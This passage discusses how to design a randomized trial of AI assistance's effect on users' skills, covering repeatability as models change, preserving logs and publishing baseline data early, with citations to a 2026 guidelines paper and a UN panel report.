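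*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds transparency, repeatability and verification to the usual standards for a valid experiment. This trial would be hard to repeat exactly, because the models people used will have changed or disappeared. The researchers could run the hints assistant on a model whose weights they can download and keep, but participants who found it weaker than their usual assistant might use a different one. At a minimum, the researchers should save the instructions, the tests and the logs.

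Governments are unlikely to wait two or three years for the results. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can act on weak evidence now, or wait and perhaps be too late. Researchers could help by immediately publishing the trial's baseline data, including how well heavy users do without AI and how well they recognize its mistakes. Only the independent committee should see the comparison between groups before the trial ends, because participants who read that their group was declining might try harder or give up.
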